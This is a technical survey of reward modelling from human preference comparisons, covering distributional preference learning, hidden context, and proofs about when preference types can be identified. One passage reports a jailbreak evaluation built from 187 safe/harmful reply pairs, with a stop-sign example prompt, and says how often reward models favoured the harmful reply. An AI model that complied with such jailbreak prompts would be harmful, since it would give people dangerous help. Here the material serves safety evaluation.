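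The categorical version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Its loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen response draws the higher score, counting a tie as half.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues define

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²]),

with the variance and the average taken over responses. If the means have a variance of 1 and the average variance within a response is 0.25, r² is 0.8. They interpret the remaining 0.2 as the share of variation due to hidden context.

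### Helpfulness and harmlessness labels

They tested DPL on Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, in which the rater's instruction is the hidden context. The instruction was not really hidden at first, because most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke bad behaviour and so revealed which standard applied. To prevent this, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human rater, the two agreed 63% of the time.

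They then trained versions of Llama-2-7B on each kind of label separately and on both together:

| Labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions r² falls when the labels are combined, as it should, but its level depends heavily on the version. An r² of 0.53 corresponds to two mixed standards in one column and a single standard in the other, so a developer who got that value on a new dataset couldn't tell whether the data contained hidden groups. Part of the difference may come from a term rewarding spread-out distributions, which the experimenters added to the categorical loss to stabilise training.

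They also tested whether the distributions could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful article above a refusal. DPL also gave the article the higher mean, but with a wider distribution, because the article is both helpful and harmful.

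A cautious developer can rank responses by a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, which for a normal distribution is μ(a) − 2.33·s(a).

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
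| Mean-and-variance DPL, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL does worse than the standard model when it ranks by the mean, so the whole benefit comes from the cautious rule. With that rule, the categorical version fails on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. The mean-and-variance version fails on 38, a reduction that could easily be chance in a test this small. The cautious models also lose about two points of accuracy on helpfulness.

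### Later work on distributions of scores

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues had no dataset in which several people judged each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two such datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Excluding cases where people had at most slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

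Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the disagreements by hand. Differences in the amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. So simulated users with different tastes in length at least reflect a real source of disagreement. But the disagreements were sorted by pair and not by person, so we can't tell from these figures whether someone who wants more detail in one answer wants it in the next.

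Standard reward models largely missed these disagreements. One model, trained on the aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5, separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when they had strong and opposite preferences. Models that predict distributions, trained on all the individual judgments, were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. Their AUROC was 0.16 higher, a substantial improvement on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair.

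*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the mean-and-variance version. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices the same, so pairwise choices can't determine the scale. This is only a limited problem for DPL, because the doubling doesn't change r² or the 1st-percentile ranking either.

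A more serious problem is that most prompts have too few responses. For n responses to one prompt, the model has 2n − 2 unknowns after we fix the level and scale, but the data contain at most n(n − 1)/2 different win rates. Two responses give one win rate for two unknowns, and three responses give three for four. A dataset with two responses to each prompt therefore can't determine their spreads separately, and the model has to infer them from similar responses to other prompts.

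In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a plain mean-and-variance model did about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the mean-and-variance model scored 73.2% and the Bradley-Terry model scored 71.7% after training on MultiPref. After training on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset of the same kind, they scored 78.7% and 79.4% respectively.

To address this, they add two coarse labels to each response, showing whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. If 84% of judgments put a response above 0 and 16% put it above 2, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With these labels, accuracy rose to between 78% and 84% on the same two datasets. But the labels came from another reward model or from a large language model acting as judge, so some of the improvement may come from that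 model's ability to identify good responses rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object to the normal distribution because it has only one peak. In 28% of HelpSteer2 responses, people's helpfulness ratings formed separate clusters, though with so few ratings for each response, a gap can easily arise by chance. The researchers built a reward model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, as image generators do with pictures. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have any shape.

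The model produced separate peaks for 63% of the responses on which annotators strongly disagreed about helpfulness, giving both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those on which they nearly agreed. Its distributions were closer to the human helpfulness ratings than a single distribution used for every response, but for correctness the result depended on how closeness was measured. This version of the model learned from numerical ratings, so the result doesn't show that pairwise choices could reveal the same shapes.

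### Why a distribution of scores does not name types

DPL draws the scores of two responses independently, but one person's opinions of them are often related. Suppose half the users value *a* at 3 and *b* at 2, while the other half are harder to please and value *a* at 1 and *b* at 0. Everyone prefers *a*. But if we draw the two scores independently, *b* scores higher a quarter of the time, when we draw 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*. To match the unanimous preference, DPL has to make the distributions narrower or move them further apart, so it misstates how users value the responses even though its predictions are right.

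Assuming a normal distribution can also mislead a cautious developer. In the student example, 20% of students value the grant information at 10 relative to other content, and 80% value it at −1. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4. A normal distribution with those values has its 1st percentile at about −9, although no student values the information below −1. The 1st-percentile rule would therefore reject the grant information, because the minority's high value increases the standard deviation and so lowers the 1st percentile.

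A wide distribution doesn't show that users have lasting differences, either. Saravanan and colleagues prove that pooled two-way choices can't separate lasting differences between users from inconsistency in each user's choices.

Even if DPL estimated the distribution for every response perfectly, it would not identify the types, because it ignores which choices came from the same person. If 20% of users strongly dislike one response and 20% strongly dislike another, DPL gives the same two distributions whether or not the two groups are the same people.

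## Proofs that one comparison per person does not reveal the types

Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof that no method can identify the types when each person makes only one choice, even if it is a better model than distributional preference learning. The types could only be inferred from how the same person's choices relate to each other, and one choice per person provides no such information.

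### Two opposed camps

They assume that the reward of a response depends on known features, such as relevance and style, and that each person gives every feature a weight. If β is a person's list of weights and ψ(a) is the list of features of response *a*, the reward is β·ψ(a), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. People of the same type share the same β. Lemma 4.1 states that if each person makes one two-way choice, the choices do not identify the distribution of β in the population, however many people take part.

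For the proof, suppose half the users hold β and the other half hold −β. If the first camp values *a* above *b* by t, the other camp values *b* above *a* by t, and the share of people who pick *a* is

½·σ(t) + ½·σ(−t) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair splits evenly, whatever β is. Two camps that disagree about length produce the same win rates as two camps that disagree about tone, and so does a population in which nobody cares about either.

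One such case is enough to prove the lemma. But a dataset in which every pair splits evenly would be very unusual, and the types might become visible once one camp is larger.

### What cancels out of the votes

The problem remains even if one camp is larger. The function σ(t) − ½ is odd, so its value at −t is minus its value at t. A person who prefers *a* by t and a person who prefers *b* by t therefore produce the same win rates as two indifferent people.

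Suppose 80% of users hold β and 20% hold −β. The share who pick *a* is

0.8·σ(t) + 0.2·σ(−t) = 0.6·σ(t) + 0.2.

Now suppose 60% hold β and the other 40% are indifferent, so they pick *a* half the time. The share is

0.6·σ(t) + 0.4·½ = 0.6·σ(t) + 0.2.

The formulas agree for every t, so they agree on every pair, and unlimited pooled choices can't separate the two populations. For a pair with t = 2 they compare as follows:

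| | 80% hold β, 20% hold −β | 60% hold β, 40% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pick *a* | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Average reward difference | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Variance of the reward difference | 2.56 | 0.96 |
| Users who would rather have *b* | 20% | 0% |

A developer who gives everyone *a* disappoints a fifth of the users in the divided population and nobody in the other, so personalisation would be worthwhile only in the divided population.

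Many more populations fit the same votes. The win rates show that holders of β outnumber holders of −β by 60% of the population, but they don't determine the views of the other 40%. Those people could be indifferent, split evenly between β and −β, or split evenly between opposite views on some unrelated feature.

We can state this for any distribution of types. If f(β) is the density of people who hold β, then

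f(β) = ½[f(β) + f(−β)] + ½[f(β) − f(−β)].

The first bracket is symmetric around zero, since swapping β and −β leaves it unchanged. When we average σ(t) − ½ over the population, this symmetric part contributes zero on every pair, so the win rates depend only on the other bracket, the odd part of f. The same cancellation occurs under any rule, not just Bradley-Terry, in which a person's chance of picking *a* depends only on the reward difference and reversing that difference swaps the chances of *a* and *b*.

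Economists encountered this problem much earlier, when studying yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a product. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) calls it a "fundamental identification problem" and proposes a way around it. If everyone dislikes higher prices, the weight on price has the same sign for everybody, so no two people can have exactly opposite weights that cancel out. The odd part then determines the whole distribution. For chatbots, the equivalent might be that everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, other things being equal.

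An analyst can partly test the assumption that nobody has an opposite and nobody is indifferent. If it held, the excesses of each β over −β would add up to 100% of the population. In the example they add up to only 60%, so the assumption is false there. The test does not show whether opposition or indifference explains the shortfall.

### Noise, fixed camps and forced answers

Linear rewards are a strong assumption, and so is a choice rule that depends only on reward differences. Saravanan and colleagues use neither. They take one question at a time and allow three underlying answers: +1 for preferring *a*, −1 for preferring *b*, and 0 for anything else, such as a tie or a refusal to compare. If we could put the question to the same person many times, that person's answers would have some average, m, between −1 and +1. Three quantities then describe the population:

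- **Aggregate preference, μ**, is the mean of m over all people.
- **Persistent disagreement, τ**, is the variance of m from person to person. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however erratic they are.
- **Non-binary mass, α**, is the average chance of the answer 0.

Most interfaces demand a choice. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person whose answer would have been 0 then flips a fair coin, so the share of votes for *a* is (1 + μ)/2. Pooled votes therefore determine μ. Their Theorem 3.1 gives every combination of the other two quantities that fits the same votes:

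0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limits follow from a constraint on each person's average answer, m. For example, a person who answers 0 on 30% of occasions can't have an average above 0.7 or below −0.7. Averaging this constraint over people gives the limit on α. For the limit on τ, note that m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m², which equals τ + μ², is at most 1 − α.

Every point inside the limits is also possible. A population of identical people has τ = 0, and a population in which each person always gives the same answer (+1, 0 or −1) reaches the upper limit on τ. Mixing these two populations gives every value in between.

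For example, if *a* wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4. Everyone might pick *a* 70% of the time (τ = 0, α = 0), or 70% of people might always pick *a* while 30% always pick *b* (τ = 0.84, α = 0). Or 40% might always prefer *a* while 60% have no preference (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6). Only a unanimous vote removes the ambiguity, because the limits on τ and α are then both zero.

An even split has μ = 0 and allows the widest range:

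| What lies behind the 50:50 split | τ | α | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same tendencies and chooses at random | 0 | 0 | Treat the disagreement as noise |
| Two equal camps hold firm, opposite views | 1 | 0 | Personalise |
| Nobody has a preference, and the interface forces a choice | 0 | 1 | Ask further, or don't take a side |

By Corollary 3.3, any test that uses anonymous votes to distinguish two such worlds is wrong half the time or more in at least one of them. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three groups of questions that called for different responses but had matching values of μ. A rule based only on 512 anonymous votes per question performed near chance.

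Assuming that people with no preference choose by a fair coin flip is optimistic. Suppose 40% of people have no preference but choose the longer response three times in four, while the rest are evenly divided. The longer response then gets 60% of the votes, even though people with a preference don't favour it overall, so pooled votes don't determine even μ.

### Average utility is also out of reach

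A developer who can't learn the types might settle for learning the average utility of each response. Shirali and colleagues argue that an average is the only sensible target anyway. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, so a rule for combining rewards should still give the same ranking of responses. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards meet this requirement.

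The product of utilities fails this condition because adding a constant to one person's values can change the ranking without changing either person's choices. For example, the product ranks a response with values 2 and 2 above one with values 3 and 1, by 4 to 3. If we add 10 to the second person's value for each response, the product ranks the other response higher, by 33 to 24.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled choices don't always reveal people's average utilities either. Their Theorem 3.4 assumes that people always pick the response they value more. Even with unlimited choices, any method that turns them into a fixed set of scores will rank the average utilities wrongly for some population.

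In the student example, the votes are 80 to 20 whether the low-income students value the grant information a little or a lot, so the method must return the same ranking in both cases, and that ranking is wrong in one of them.

The theorem assumes that people always choose the option they prefer, so their choices give no sign of how strongly they feel. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended the impossibility to Bradley-Terry choices, which do give some sign, and Proposition 5.1 of Shirali and colleagues extends it to every continuous choice rule. Shirali and colleagues define a ranking as learnable if some method can beat chance by a fixed margin after a number of votes that depends only on that margin and the average rewards. The ranking by average reward is not learnable in this sense.

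Their simplest proof concentrates the same average in fewer and fewer people. Suppose *a* leads *b* by 1 on average:

| Who cares | Their preference for *a* | Share of votes for *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 73.1% |
| 10%, the rest indifferent | 10 | 55.0% |
| 1%, the rest indifferent | 100 | 50.5% |
| 0.1%, the rest indifferent | 1,000 | 50.05% |

The average lead never changes, but the votes approach coin flips. A method that needed only a fixed number of votes would have to favour *a* from votes that are practically coin flips. By the same argument with the names swapped, it would also have to favour *b*. With n responses there are n! possible rankings, and a method can't produce every one of them with a probability above 1/n!.

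In every row of the table *a* wins a majority, so this proof shows only that the number of votes needed has no upper limit. Another of their constructions gives exactly the same vote shares for different populations. Suppose two equally common types pick *a* over *b* with probabilities ⅔ + d and ⅔ − d. Together they always give *a* two thirds of the votes, but the average lead of *a* grows with d, from 0.69 when d is 0 to 1.41 when d is 0.3, because a person who picks *a* 97% of the time must value it far more than *b*.

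We can use this to build a population whose votes split 50:50 even though *a* leads by 0.36 on average. Half the population consists of the two types with d = 0.3, and everyone in the other half picks *b* two thirds of the time. Swapping the names *a* and *b* gives a population with the same votes in which *b* leads.

If rewards are linear in known features, the average reward is easier to recover. For small t, σ(t) is close to ½ + t/4, so when two responses are similar enough that nobody strongly prefers either, the win rate is about ½ plus a quarter of the average reward difference. Linearity lets the developer extend this result to larger differences. This is why the two populations in the 80/20 example have the same average as well as the same votes.

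The method works only for pairs that are nearly tied for every user, including those who care most. If only 1% of users have any preference, as in the third row of the table, the approximation holds only when the win rate is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. Measuring a difference that small takes a very large number of votes.

Shirali and colleagues wanted to correct DPO using the variance of the reward difference across users, because a win rate is roughly σ(average difference) plus a term proportional to that variance. They prove in Proposition 5.2 that no *M-estimator* can recover the variance in general from anonymous choices. An M-estimator chooses the estimate with the smallest total loss, where each comparison adds its own term to the total. With unlimited data, that total depends on the users only through the win rates.

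The impossibility result extends beyond M-estimators. In the 80/20 example, the pooled choices follow the same distribution in both populations, but the variance is 2.56 in one and 0.96 in the other, so no method can get both variances right.

### A theorem that two types are identifiable

In their survey of the Bradley-Terry model, Fang and colleagues call mixtures of such models "notoriously difficult to analyze". It was an open question whether win rates could identify even two types until Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that they generically can in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2022). Their Theorem 4.1 shows that if a population has exactly two Bradley-Terry types, the win rates for all pairs among five or more responses determine the size of each type and all of its scores, except for a set of populations with measure zero.

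This looks like a contradiction. Both populations in the 80/20 example have exactly two types, and no number of responses separates them.

To see how the theorem works, write x_i for the exponential of the first type's reward for response i, y_i for the same quantity in the other type, and p for the first type's share of the population. The Bradley-Terry rule then gives one equation for each pair:

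p·x_i/(x_i + x_j) + (1 − p)·y_i/(y_i + y_j) = the win rate of i over j.

The level of each type's rewards is arbitrary, so we can set x_1 = y_1 = 1. With n responses there are then 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 equations. Four responses give only six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine, so five is the smallest number that could determine the unknowns.

Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, because these equations are not linear. Zhang and colleagues multiply out the fractions to get polynomial equations, and then use a *Gröbner basis*. This is a rewritten list of polynomials with the same solutions, from which one can find the unknowns more easily. They give a small example with unknowns x_1 and x_2 and a parameter t:

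x_1·x_2 − 2 = 0 and t·x_1·x_2 + x_1 − 1 = 0.

The rewritten equations are x_1 + (2t − 1) = 0 and (2t − 1)·x_2 + 2 = 0. They have exactly one solution for every t except ½, where the coefficient 2t − 1 is zero and there is no solution. We can therefore find possible exceptions by checking where the coefficients are zero.

The same idea works for larger systems. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a polynomial system almost always has at least a certain number of solutions, and has exactly that number at one test point where no coefficient is zero, then it has exactly that number almost everywhere. Once the lower bound is known, counting the solutions for one such population therefore gives the number for almost all populations.

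In the test population, 30% of people have the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other 70% have the scores 1, 8, 9, 3, 2. The algebra program Magma found exactly two solutions, which describe the same population with the type names swapped. Each further response adds two unknown scores, and its equations reduce to linear ones that almost always have a single solution.

### Why opposed camps are exceptions

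A set of measure zero can still contain the cases of interest. With five responses, nine numbers describe a two-type population. If the camps are exactly opposed, each y_i must equal 1/x_i, so one camp's scores determine the other's and only five numbers remain free. Such populations have no volume in the nine-dimensional space, just as a line has no area. A population with an indifferent type also has only five free numbers, since every y_i is 1. Both populations in the 80/20 example are therefore exceptions and don't contradict the theorem.

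Zhang and colleagues give an example with two equal camps. In one version, one camp ranks responses 1 and 2 above the rest, and the other camp ranks them both below the rest. In another version, one camp likes response 1 and dislikes response 2, and the other camp does the reverse. In both versions, people split evenly on every pair. Zhang and colleagues consider such cases special enough to exclude by assumption.

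Exact opposition is implausible, because people who disagree about length would mostly still agree that a correct answer is better than a wrong one. An indifferent group is more plausible. So is a population with a single shared taste, which is also an exception because the share p could then have any value.

More importantly, the win rates change smoothly with the scores, so populations close to an exception are almost as hard to tell apart. Suppose the reward differences of the 20% minority depart from exact opposition to the majority's by up to 0.1. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, so no win rate changes by more than 0.2 × ¼ × 0.1 = 0.005. This population is identifiable in principle if its scores avoid the exceptional set, but all its win rates are within half a percentage point of those from the population with 40% indifferent users.

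On a pair that splits 73 to 27, it takes about 30,000 votes for half a percentage point to equal twice the sampling error. If the departure from opposition is 0.01, it takes about three million. Chatbot Arena averaged about 200 votes per pair of models in January 2024. Zhang and colleagues leave open how many comparisons a good estimate would need in general.

Types are also hard to recover when they are too similar. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a test of a Bradley-Terry mixture on artificial data with known scores. The fitting method recovered the scores in most settings but failed when there were many types with highly correlated scores. It also failed, for any number of types, when noise made most comparisons uninformative.

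### The assumptions that decide the matter

*MoPLEx* (2026), which studies mixtures of rankings, gives an example that helps to show how single choices can sometimes reveal who holds which combination of views. In one population, half the people rank four responses A > B > C > D, and the other half rank them B > A > D > C. In a second population, half rank them A > B > D > C, and half B > A > C > D. People who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but D to C in the second.

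If everyone chooses consistently, the two populations give identical win rates. Even rankings of three responses from each person would not separate them.

Now let people make Bradley-Terry choices, with a gap of 1 between neighbouring responses in each ranking. In the first population A beats C 88% of the time and D 84%, and in the other population A beats C 84% of the time and D 88%. So the evidence about who disagrees with whom over C and D is a difference of four percentage points in how often people choose the response they rank lower, in pairs that everybody ranks the same way.

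That evidence depends on the assumed curve being accurate. If some people are simply more careful than others, or if their choices follow a slightly different curve from σ, an analyst could easily misread a difference of this size. Saravanan and colleagues assume no curve and no relation between one question and the next. The ambiguity they describe remains however many questions people answer in total, as long as the votes are anonymous.

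The number of types matters just as much. With K types and n responses there are Kn − 1 unknowns, so the equations can't determine them unless n is at least 2K + 1. Three types need at least seven responses, and ten types need at least 21. Having enough equations would not prove that the types can be identified, and Zhang and colleagues prove nothing for more than two types. With five responses, a developer who wrongly assumes two types has little chance of noticing, because there are ten equations for nine unknowns, which leaves only one to check the assumption.

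*MoPLEx* also contains a more pessimistic result, that mixtures of K types are unidentifiable from rankings of m responses when m is at most 2K − 1. This includes pairs (m = 2) even when there are only two types. Two types could still be generically identifiable, because unidentifiable here means that some mixtures share the same distribution, and generic identifiability allows for such exceptions. In the accompanying simulation, pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing at recovering three or four types.

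Chidambaram and colleagues allow any number of types, including opposed and indifferent ones, while Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two and set the exceptions aside. A developer can't choose between these assumptions from pooled votes, except to the limited extent possible when there are more equations than unknowns.

Ordinary preference data also fall far short of what the positive theorem requires. Most prompts come with two responses, which give one win rate for three unknowns. A reward model can make up for the missing data only under the assumption that tastes carry over from one prompt to another, which the two-type theorem doesn't cover. Collecting linked choices, repeated choices or choices among three options would reduce the need for such assumptions.

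## Proofs of what linked, repeated and three-way choices reveal

Two answers from each person are enough to distinguish the population in which 80% hold β and 20% hold −β from the one in which 60% hold β and 40% are indifferent. Pooled votes look the same for both populations.

### Two linked answers

Suppose each person answers two questions, and β favours *a* by 2 in both. In either population, *a* wins 72.8% of the votes on each question. A holder of β picks *a* both times with probability σ(2)², or about 78%, while an indifferent person does so a quarter of the time. Adding up the groups gives:

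| Answers from one person | 80% hold β, 20% hold −β | 60% hold β, 40% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| *a* both times | 62.3% | 56.5% |
| *b* both times | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| One of each | 21.0% | 32.6% |

The last row differs most. People with a preference in either direction give one answer of each kind 21% of the time, and indifferent people do so half the time. With about 65 people, the gap between 21.0% and 32.6% would be twice the sampling error.

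This works in general because replacing β with −β reverses the sign of σ(t) − ½ on both questions, so the product of the two values stays the same. Pairs of answers therefore provide the information that pooled votes lack about the symmetric part of the distribution of types.

### Estimating the variance from linked answers

Shirali and colleagues use linked answers for a different goal, to get closer to the ranking by average utility. Write D for the average utility difference between *a* and *b*, and V for the variance of that difference across users. The win rate of *a* is then approximately

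σ(D) + ½·σ″(D)·V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. Linked choices make it possible to estimate V.

Let J₁ be the probability that a person who judges the pair twice picks *a* both times, and J₂ the probability that the person picks *a* and then *b*. The sum J₁ + J₂ is the ordinary win rate, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing by the squared slope of σ converts it into a variance of utility differences:

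V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(D)².

In the population with opposed camps, this gives 2.93 (the true variance is 2.56). In the population with indifferent users, it gives 1.10 (the true variance is 0.96). The estimate is about 15% too high in both cases, but the two populations are still easy to tell apart. These figures use the true D, which a developer doesn't know, so the training procedure uses the current model's estimate instead.

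The people who supply the data don't have to judge the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on any two questions that one person answered, then apply it to the case where both questions are the same. The result depends on how well the model extrapolates to that case.

The correction can also increase the error. If we know V exactly and solve the corrected formula for D, we get 1.23 for the population with indifferent users and 1.69 for the one with opposed camps. The true value is 1.2 in both, and the uncorrected formula gives 0.99. The approximation works when most users are fairly close to the average, but it overestimates D when the camps are far apart.

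In a small simulation with three equally common types, ordinary DPO favoured responses that suited the middle type, although responses that suited either of the outer types had higher average utility. The corrected version favoured the higher-utility responses, but the correction the theory recommends was too weak, and strengthening it brought the trained model closer to the ideal one.

### Why direct training has to discard disagreements

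Suppose a developer knows everyone's type and gets one answer from each type on every pair. Keeping only the unanimous answers works, as in the experiment on text length, but it seems wasteful.

Theorem 6.2 of Shirali and colleagues applies to methods like DPO, whose loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give them. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry choices and more than three types, all equally common. It shows that if minimising any such loss finds the best model for every possible population, given unlimited data, then the loss must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

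The proof is based on how each pattern of answers changes the model's estimate of D. Let g be the slope of the loss for one pattern in which the types disagree, such as "three types pick *a* and one picks *b*". At the true value of D, the slopes for all the patterns must average to zero, whatever the types' choice probabilities.

We are free to pick those probabilities. Let some types be almost certain to choose *a* and others almost certain to choose *b*, balanced so that their utility differences cancel. Leave two types undecided, with probabilities p and q of choosing *a*. Only four patterns of answers can then occur with any real frequency. Considering one undecided type at a time fixes the slopes of the other three patterns in terms of g, and the condition that they average to zero becomes

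g·(2p − 1)·(2q − 1) = 0.

We can choose p and q to make both brackets nonzero, so g must be zero. The pattern therefore can't change the estimate. The argument needs at least four types because it requires two undecided types and a firm type on each side.

The waste grows quickly with the number of types. Ten types indifferent between two responses would all agree only once in 512 rounds on average. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the data with the average. This uses every answer, but the developer has to train and store all the models.

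### Asking the same question twice

Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer can first use repeated questions to determine whether a disagreement is worth modelling, without assuming anything about reward functions.

Choices of *a* and *b* again count as +1 and −1. A person whose average answer is m gives two answers whose product averages m², provided that the answers are independent once we know who the person is. Across the population, the product averages τ + μ², since μ is the mean of m and τ is its variance. Subtracting μ² leaves

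covariance of one person's two answers = τ.

We can also express this in terms of how often answers differ. Two answers differ with probability (1 − average product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person asked twice, so

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2.

In both of the populations above, two randomly chosen people disagree 39.6% of the time. A person asked the same question twice contradicts their first answer 21.0% of the time in the population with opposed camps and 32.6% of the time in the other. So τ is 0.37 in the first population and 0.14 in the second. The numerator in Shirali and colleagues' variance formula is τ/4.

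If τ is zero, a developer gains nothing by personalising the answer. A large τ shows that people differ in a lasting way, though perhaps only in how they read the instructions. τ describes a single question, so it doesn't show whether the same people form the minority on other questions.

When μ is already known accurately, 100 repeated pairs (100 people each answering the same question twice) are enough to estimate τ with a standard error of at most 0.1. Few prompts would get that many repeated answers, so a developer might average τ over many questions instead. If each question has only a few ordinary votes, the obvious estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where n is the number of votes on the question. For five votes on an evenly divided question, this bias is 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues give a formula that removes it.

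### When people remember their first answer

The weak assumption is that a person's repeated answers are independent. Someone who sees the same two responses again may remember their first choice and repeat it, either to be consistent or to save time.

Suppose a share r of second answers copy the first. The rate of disagreement within a person is then multiplied by 1 − r. If r is 36%, the rate in the population with indifferent users drops from 32.6% to 21.0%. Its answers to the repeated question then become identical to those of the population with opposed camps, so even unlimited repeats would no longer separate the two.

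A longer gap between the questions should reduce copying, but it gives people time to change their standards, as Arena voters seem to have done. Such changes make a person's own answers disagree more, which makes τ look smaller.

Habits can cause the same trouble as memory. Suppose nobody has a preference and everyone picks the response on the left. If each person sees the responses in the same order both times, no one changes their answer, and the data look like two firm camps. Randomising the order separately each time solves this particular problem.

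Asking two different questions also keeps people from copying their earlier answer, but the developer then needs a model of how a person's answers to the two questions are related, such as the assumption that the same weights β apply to both. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on simulated people whose repeated answers were independent, so it is unclear how much remembering an earlier answer matters in practice.

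### Allowing people to decline

Repeated questions can't distinguish someone who chooses erratically from someone who has no preference but has to pick anyway, because in both cases the second answer is unrelated to the first. A "no preference" button can distinguish them. Saravanan and colleagues show that the share of people who press it equals α, the share of answers that a forced choice would hide. The share who pick *a* minus the share who pick *b* still gives μ. This requires only one answer per person and no identifiers.

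The button doesn't reveal τ, so a developer can't use it to tell two firm camps from a population choosing at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeats and the button to determine μ, τ and α together.

In their simulation, ordinary votes alone did no better than chance. A rule that added repeats could identify the divided questions but misjudged those on which people had no preference. A rule that used the button alone could not tell divided people from inconsistent ones. A rule that used both repeats and the button reliably identified all three kinds of question.

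A real button is harder to interpret. Someone who would choose *a* 60% of the time might press it to avoid a difficult decision, so α depends partly on how the interface words the option. A single button also gives the same record for ties, refusals and cases where both responses are bad, which call for different remedies. Separate buttons, like those on Chatbot Arena, would help distinguish these cases.

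### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person for the best of three responses. Their argument rests on a theorem about consumer choice by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. It states that one choice among three or more options from each of an unlimited number of people determines the whole distribution of β, under these conditions:

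- **The choice model.** Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward.
- **Limited extremes.** Very large weights are rare enough that the averages of β, β², β³ and so on determine the distribution. Normal and uniform distributions meet this condition, as does any population with a finite number of types.
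- **Continuous variation.** The features vary smoothly and in every direction, and the data include responses that barely differ.
- **Independence.** The responses people see don't depend on their weights.

The developer does not need to know the number of types, and opposed or indifferent groups are no longer exceptions.

To see why a third response helps, suppose holders of β value *a* t more than either *b* or *c*, and holders of −β value it t less than either. A holder of β picks *a* with probability e^t/(e^t + 2), which is 78.7% when t = 2. For the same t, a holder of −β picks *a* 6.3% of the time. An indifferent person picks it 33.3% of the time.

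Two opposed camps of equal size therefore give *a* 42.5% of the votes, which distinguishes them from indifferent people. Supporters of *a* concentrate their votes on it, while its opponents split theirs between *b* and *c*. In the 80/20 population, *a* gets 64.2% of the votes, compared with 60.6% in the population with indifferent users.

Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, the working-paper version of the theorem, prove the general result by looking at responses that are nearly equal. For small t, the chance of picking *a* is

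- ½ + t/4 − t³/48 + … with two responses, and
- ⅓ + 2t/9 + t²/27 − t³/81 + … with three.

Averaging over the population replaces t, t² and t³ with their averages. The first series has no t² term or other even powers, so the variance of people's preferences doesn't affect the votes there, but it does in the second series. A developer could recover the average of every power of β by measuring how vote shares curve as the features change.

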